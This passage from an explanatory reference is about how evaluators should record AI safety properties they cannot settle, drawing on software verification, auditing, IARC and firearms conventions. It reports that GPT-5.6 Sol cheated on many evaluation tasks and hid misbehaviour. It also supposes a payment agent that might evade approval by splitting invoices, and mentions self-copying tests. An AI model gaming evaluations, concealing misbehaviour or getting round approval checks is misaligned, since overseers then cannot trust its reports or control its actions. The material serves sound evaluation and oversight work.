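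When applying these criteria, the developer must include a safety margin for uncertainty, which has to allow for tests that failed to draw out the model's full abilities and for improvements after the assessment. The developer must then send the EU's AI Office a report with its reasons for accepting the risks, the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This report must be unredacted unless national security law requires redactions, but the public may get only a summary.

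Some of these commitments suit self-modifying systems well. The report must cover how the developer uses the model to build or evaluate other models. The developer must also update the report if the model's abilities change materially, for example because it has gained new tools. If the developer made the change deliberately and plans to release it, they must finish the update before the release. For other changes, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of them. An agent that writes itself a new tool could therefore operate for a while under a report that describes its earlier version.

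According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The code calls for developers to explain their uncertainties but, unlike several older fields, has no standard way to record that a property is undetermined.

### "Unknown" in software verification

In the annual Competition on Software Verification, automatic tools check whether programs have properties such as never reaching a certain error. A tool can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". The competition also scores a crash or timeout as "unknown".

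In recent competitions, a tool has earned 2 points for correctly proving that a property holds and 1 point for correctly finding a violation. A wrong "true" costs 32 points, a wrong "false" costs 16, and "unknown" scores 0. If a tool has probability q of being right when it answers "true", its expected score is

2q − 32(1 − q),

which is positive only if q is above 32/34, or about 94%. The same figure applies to "false". The scoring therefore discourages guessing, and it makes a false assurance of safety the most expensive mistake.

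A tool can avoid every mistake by always reporting "unknown". It would score zero, but its vendor could truthfully advertise that it had never been wrong. Anyone comparing tools or assessors therefore needs to know how often each one reports "unknown" as well as how often it is wrong. AI companies' evaluations have no equivalent of the 32-point penalty, so a developer who wrongly guesses that a model is safe may face no penalty.

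### The auditor's disclaimer of opinion

Financial auditors sometimes can't tell whether a company's accounts are right, perhaps because a fire destroyed its records. An international standard, ISA 705, specifies what they should write:

| Situation | Problem is serious but limited | Problem could affect the accounts as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
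| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a disclaimer, the auditor states that they express no opinion and explains why they couldn't get the evidence. This prevents readers from mistaking a failed audit for a clean one. The standard also generally forbids the auditor from adding a clean opinion on one part of the same accounts, since readers might take it as reassurance about the whole.

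A company could try to exploit the disclaimer by hiding evidence that would lead to an adverse opinion. Under ISA 705, auditors should therefore ask management to lift any restriction it has imposed, and inform the board if management refuses. If auditors can't get the evidence another way and the possible effects are serious enough, they should resign if that is legal and practicable, and disclaim an opinion if it isn't. Auditors could also misuse a disclaimer to avoid an awkward finding, so they must still describe any serious errors they know about.

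Apollo Research's decision to give no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was much like an auditor's disclaimer of opinion, but the consequences are different. A disclaimer can drive away a company's lenders and investors, so management has a strong reason to produce the missing records. An AI developer often loses little when an evaluator can't reach a conclusion. The evaluator's report will only have a similar effect if customers or regulators treat an undetermined property as a problem.

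### "Not classifiable" at the cancer agency

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) sorts substances and activities by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Group 1 is for those that do, such as tobacco smoke, Group 2A for those that probably do, and Group 2B for those that possibly do. Group 3 is for anything "not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans", and includes about half of the roughly 1,000 agents IARC has evaluated.

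IARC's rules state that placement in Group 3 does not mean that something is safe, and that it often reflects large gaps in the research. This warning is meant to stop manufacturers from presenting a lack of evidence as evidence of safety.

But Group 3 also contains things that scientists have studied intensively. IARC moved coffee there in 2016 after reviewing more than 1,000 studies, some of which suggested that coffee does not cause certain cancers. In 2019 IARC abolished Group 4, which was for agents that were probably not carcinogenic, and moved the only agent ever placed in it, a chemical used to make nylon, to Group 3. A manufacturer can now use the shared label to imply that a barely tested substance is in the same position as coffee, and a campaigner can use it to imply that coffee is as uncertain as that substance. Readers can't tell from the label alone that either claim is misleading,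 because it doesn't give the reason for the classification.

### "Inconclusive" in firearms comparison

Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun. They can report an identification, an elimination or an inconclusive result. The inconclusive option lets them avoid guessing when the marks are too faint or too few, which matters because a wrong identification could send an innocent person to prison.

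Researchers disagree about how to treat inconclusive answers when they measure how accurate examiners are. In a 2014 study for the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory, David Baldwin and colleagues gave 218 examiners cartridge cases from pistols of a single model. In 2,178 comparisons the cases came from different guns. The examiners correctly eliminated 1,421 of these, wrongly identified 22 as matches and called 735 inconclusive. The error rate depends heavily on those 735 answers:

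| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not errors, but included in the total | 22 of 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Counted as errors | 757 of 2,178 | 34.8% |

The usual argument for not counting inconclusive results as errors is that an examiner who reports "inconclusive" has made no false statement. Some marks are too poor to support a conclusion, and examiners who were penalized for saying so would start to guess.

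The psychologist Itiel Dror and the legal scholar Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer can still be an error, because the marks are sometimes good enough that the examiner should have reached a conclusion. They also pointed out that examiners who know they are being tested can keep their error rate low by calling every difficult comparison inconclusive, even if they would have reached a conclusion in a real case. In 2024 Henry Swofford and colleagues proposed a compromise, in which an inconclusive answer is neither correct nor incorrect, but is appropriate or inappropriate depending on whether the examiner followed the method.

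Swofford and colleagues' distinction is the most useful for judging an individual examiner, but a court also needs to know when examiners tend to give inconclusive answers. In the Ames study, they did so in 34% of comparisons between different guns and only 1% of comparisons where the gun was the same. If same and different guns were equally likely beforehand, an inconclusive answer would raise the probability of different guns to about 97%, though a jury would probably take it as neutral. The ratio may not hold in real cases, partly because some laboratories forbid examiners to eliminate a gun of the right make and model, whatever the finer marks look like. An examiner who expects a match could also use "inconclusive" to avoid a finding that would help the defendant.

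An assessor of AI systems can report "undetermined" too readily for similar reasons. Publishing the assessor's record of past inconclusive results would make this easier to detect.

### A record for an undetermined property

The record below is this reference's own synthesis of these conventions and of the methods in earlier sections. No standards body has adopted it. It has ten entries:

1. *Property.* The exact claim, with any threshold and the conditions of the test.
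2. *Version.* The exact version that the assessor examined, preferably identified by a hash.
3. *Verdict.* Established, refuted or undetermined.
4. *Reason.* Why the evidence could not settle the claim, such as too few trials or a saturated test.
5. *Bound.* The strongest related claim that the evidence does support, or "none".
6. *Assumptions.* Whatever the bound depends on, such as independent trials or a reliable grader.
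7. *Evidence withheld.* What the assessor could not see, what they saw but could not publish, and who decided.
8. *What would settle it.* A test, proof or disclosure that would lead to a different verdict, with a rough cost.
9. *Expiry.* A date, and the changes to the system that would end the finding sooner.
10. *Meanwhile.* The safeguards that apply until somebody settles the question, and who is responsible for them.

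The fourth entry prevents the confusion that IARC's Group 3 allows. The fifth matters because the undetermined claim may be very demanding, and the same evidence may be enough to support a slightly weaker claim that a customer would be happy with. The eighth puts pressure on the developer if the cost turns out to be small.

The assessor should complete a separate record for each property, because a single verdict on "safety" would leave out either what they had established about some properties or what they had not determined about others. For example, the assessor can report that an agent's refusals are reliable and that its ability to write malware is undetermined. The summary should list the undetermined properties first, so that readers don't mistake the favorable findings for a general clearance.

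A developer could still game the record by setting the threshold for a property so strict that any result would be undetermined, or so lax that nearly any system would meet it. To prevent this, someone other than the developer should choose the threshold, or at least approve it before testing begins.

### The record for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published most of what the record requires when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measured a time horizon but didn't test it against a threshold, so the 100-hour threshold below is only an illustration. The entries on settling the question and on expiry are also suggestions, because METR gave neither.

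| Entry | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Property | On METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, Sol's 50% time horizon is below 100 hours. |
| Version | METR had the final version and a "railfree" version, both through OpenAI's programming interface. It does not specify which one attempted the tasks. |
| Verdict | Undetermined. |
| Reason | Sol cheated on many tasks. Estimates run from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the cheating. |
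| Bound | Probably at least five hours. No useful upper limit. |
| Assumptions | METR detected most of the cheating, and the remaining tasks represent the suite fairly. |
| Evidence withheld | METR also relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI that do not appear in its post. OpenAI reviewed the post and had to approve it. |
| What would settle it | Repaired tasks, more tasks that take people over 100 hours, and a new run in which Sol does not cheat. |
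| Expiry | When OpenAI changes the model, or gives it tools that METR did not test. |
| Meanwhile | OpenAI classes Sol as below its High threshold for self-improvement. METR believes it is below Critical. |

The gap in the second entry may not matter, but it would if the two versions differed in how often they cheat. METR could fill it in one sentence.

METR's belief that Sol is below the Critical threshold needs a separate record from the time horizon, because it concerns a different property and rests mainly on other evidence. If one record covered both, a reader could think that the time horizon supported the belief. METR also tested mainly what Sol could do, and much less how it tends to behave. METR reported that Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour, but a third record, on whether Sol would do anything worse, would have very little testing to list.

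### The record for an agent that rewrites its own tools

Suppose a company uses an agent called Ledger to pay its suppliers. Ledger writes its own payment tools and typically changes one every week. It is meant to get a person's approval before paying any invoice over €10,000. The company receives 2,000 such invoices a year and wants to know whether Ledger would pay fewer than one in 1,000 of them without approval.

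| Entry | Ledger |
|---|---|
| Property | Ledger pays fewer than 0.1% of invoices over €10,000 without a person's approval. |
| Version | Version 212, frozen on 2 March, with a hash of its model, prompts, memory and tools. |
| Verdict | Undetermined. |
| Reason | Too few trials. Ledger made no unapproved payment in 300 trials, but a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995. |
| Bound | Below 1%, at 95% confidence. |
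| Assumptions | The trials were independent, the invoices resembled real ones, and Ledger behaved as it would have outside a test. |
| Evidence withheld | The bank did not let the assessor examine the program that records approvals. |
| What would settle it | A new series of 2,995 trials without a failure, which takes about 100 hours at two minutes each. Alternatively, a block at the bank that Ledger cannot alter. |
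| Expiry | 1 April, or the next change to a payment tool, the approval rule or the model. |
| Meanwhile | Ledger prepares payments over €10,000, but the finance director sends them. |

The bound allows for a failure rate just under 1%, which would mean almost 20 unapproved payments a year, compared with two at the rate the company is willing to accept. If the invoices are usually correct anyway, 20 might be tolerable, and the company could settle for the weaker claim. It should make that choice openly and record the new threshold.

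Running 2,995 trials would settle the question, but the company would have to keep Ledger frozen for more than four days, and the result would hold only until the next change to a payment tool. The other option, the block at the bank, would take longer to arrange, but an assessor could examine it once and rely on it while Ledger continues to change. The block would also have to catch an invoice that Ledger splits into two smaller payments.

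If Ledger rewrites a payment tool on 5 March, the company needs a new record. The verdict is again "undetermined", but the reason is now that the system has changed, and the bound is "none". If the assessor can show that the rewrite changed only the layout of payment receipts, they may keep the old bound and add that argument to the assumptions.

### Misleading and accurate wording

Many people will read only one sentence of an assessment, so that sentence needs to be accurate by itself.

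| Misleading | Accurate |
|---|---|
| "We found no evidence that the agent can copy itself." | "The agent failed to copy itself in all 20 attempts. Its success rate on this task could still be as high as 14%." |
| "Ledger passed its safety evaluation." | "Version 212 of Ledger made no unapproved payment in 300 trials. We have not tested later versions." |
| "The model remained below the danger threshold." | "The model solved every task, so this test cannot show whether it is below the threshold." |
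| "The agent's safety is undecidable." | "We spent a month looking for a proof that the agent respects its permissions and did not find one." |
| "The results were inconclusive." | "The developer did not show us the agent's memory, so we could not check whether it stores passwords." |

"No evidence of" is the most troublesome of these phrases because an assessor can truthfully write it after a thorough search or after no search at all. The report should describe the search and estimate how likely it was to find the ability if the system had it, or state "we did not test for this" if there was no search.

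"Passed" is harmless if the reader knows the test and the pass mark. It is misleading when the test's name is broader than its content, such as when a developer calls 300 chemistry questions a "safety evaluation". The word also suggests a lasting qualification, which is wrong for an agent that may be different next week.

Cautious phrases can mislead too. "We cannot rule out that the model is dangerous" is true of every model, since no number of trials brings an upper bound to zero. Anthropic made the phrase informative for Claude Opus 4 by explaining which results had worried it. Without such an explanation, readers can't tell a serious warning from a routine disclaimer, and after seeing the same sentence in ten reports, they will probably stop paying attention to it.
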